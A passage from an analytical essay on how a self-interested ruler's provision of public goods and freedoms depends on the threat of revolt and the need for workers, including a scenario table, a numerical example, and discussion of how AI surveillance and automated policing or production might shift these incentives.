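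Sania and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices and reduce their cost. That would make the substitution more attractive, but the conclusion isn't a measurement of what happens to public services.

The saving might not last. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more compliant because they monitor themselves and one another, but that this effect fades as people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. A government that had cut services might then have to restore them or make more arrests. The study concerns everyday compliance, though, and people who no longer worry about cameras when they break minor rules may still be afraid to join a revolt.

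### Combining the two reasons

The next table shows what a purely selfish ruler who needs no backers would provide, depending on whether he fears a revolt and whether he needs people's work. A ruler who cared about the public could provide more in any of the four cases.

| Credible threat of revolt? | Needs people's work? | Predicted provision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | moderate or high for health, schools and roads, low for freedoms that help people organise | services raise output and reduce anger, while free assembly makes revolt easier |
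| no | yes | moderate, including freedoms that help the economy | he wants the tax revenue and has less reason to fear organised citizens |
| yes | no | low, with few freedoms and perhaps some handouts | restricting people costs him little revenue, but he may pay them if restrictions fail |
| no | no | none that he has to provide | only his own wishes remain |

The prediction is least certain for a ruler who both fears revolt and needs workers. In the numerical example, a ruler with no backers provides 156 units of public goods to raise revenue, and people don't revolt because each would lose 7 by taking part and expects to gain only 3.3. If they would lose only 2, they would revolt. He could prevent this by cutting public goods to about 114, which would leave him with about 31,600 instead of 32,250. To prevent it by providing more public goods, he would have to provide about 585 and would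 keep less than 5,000.

Even a ruler who lives almost entirely on taxes may respond to a threat by providing fewer public goods. This result depends partly on the model having only one public good, which means the ruler has to cut schools to cut free assembly. A ruler who could cut them separately would probably keep the schools and ban the meetings, unless the economy needed a free flow of information.

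Automation could change a ruler's position in this table, but policing and production need different machines, which may not be developed at the same time. If automated police came first, he would still need workers, so he would have a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. If automated production came first, he would lose that reason while people could still threaten him, and he might either pay them to stay quiet or restrict them more harshly. The public would depend entirely on what he wanted to give it only if he had both.
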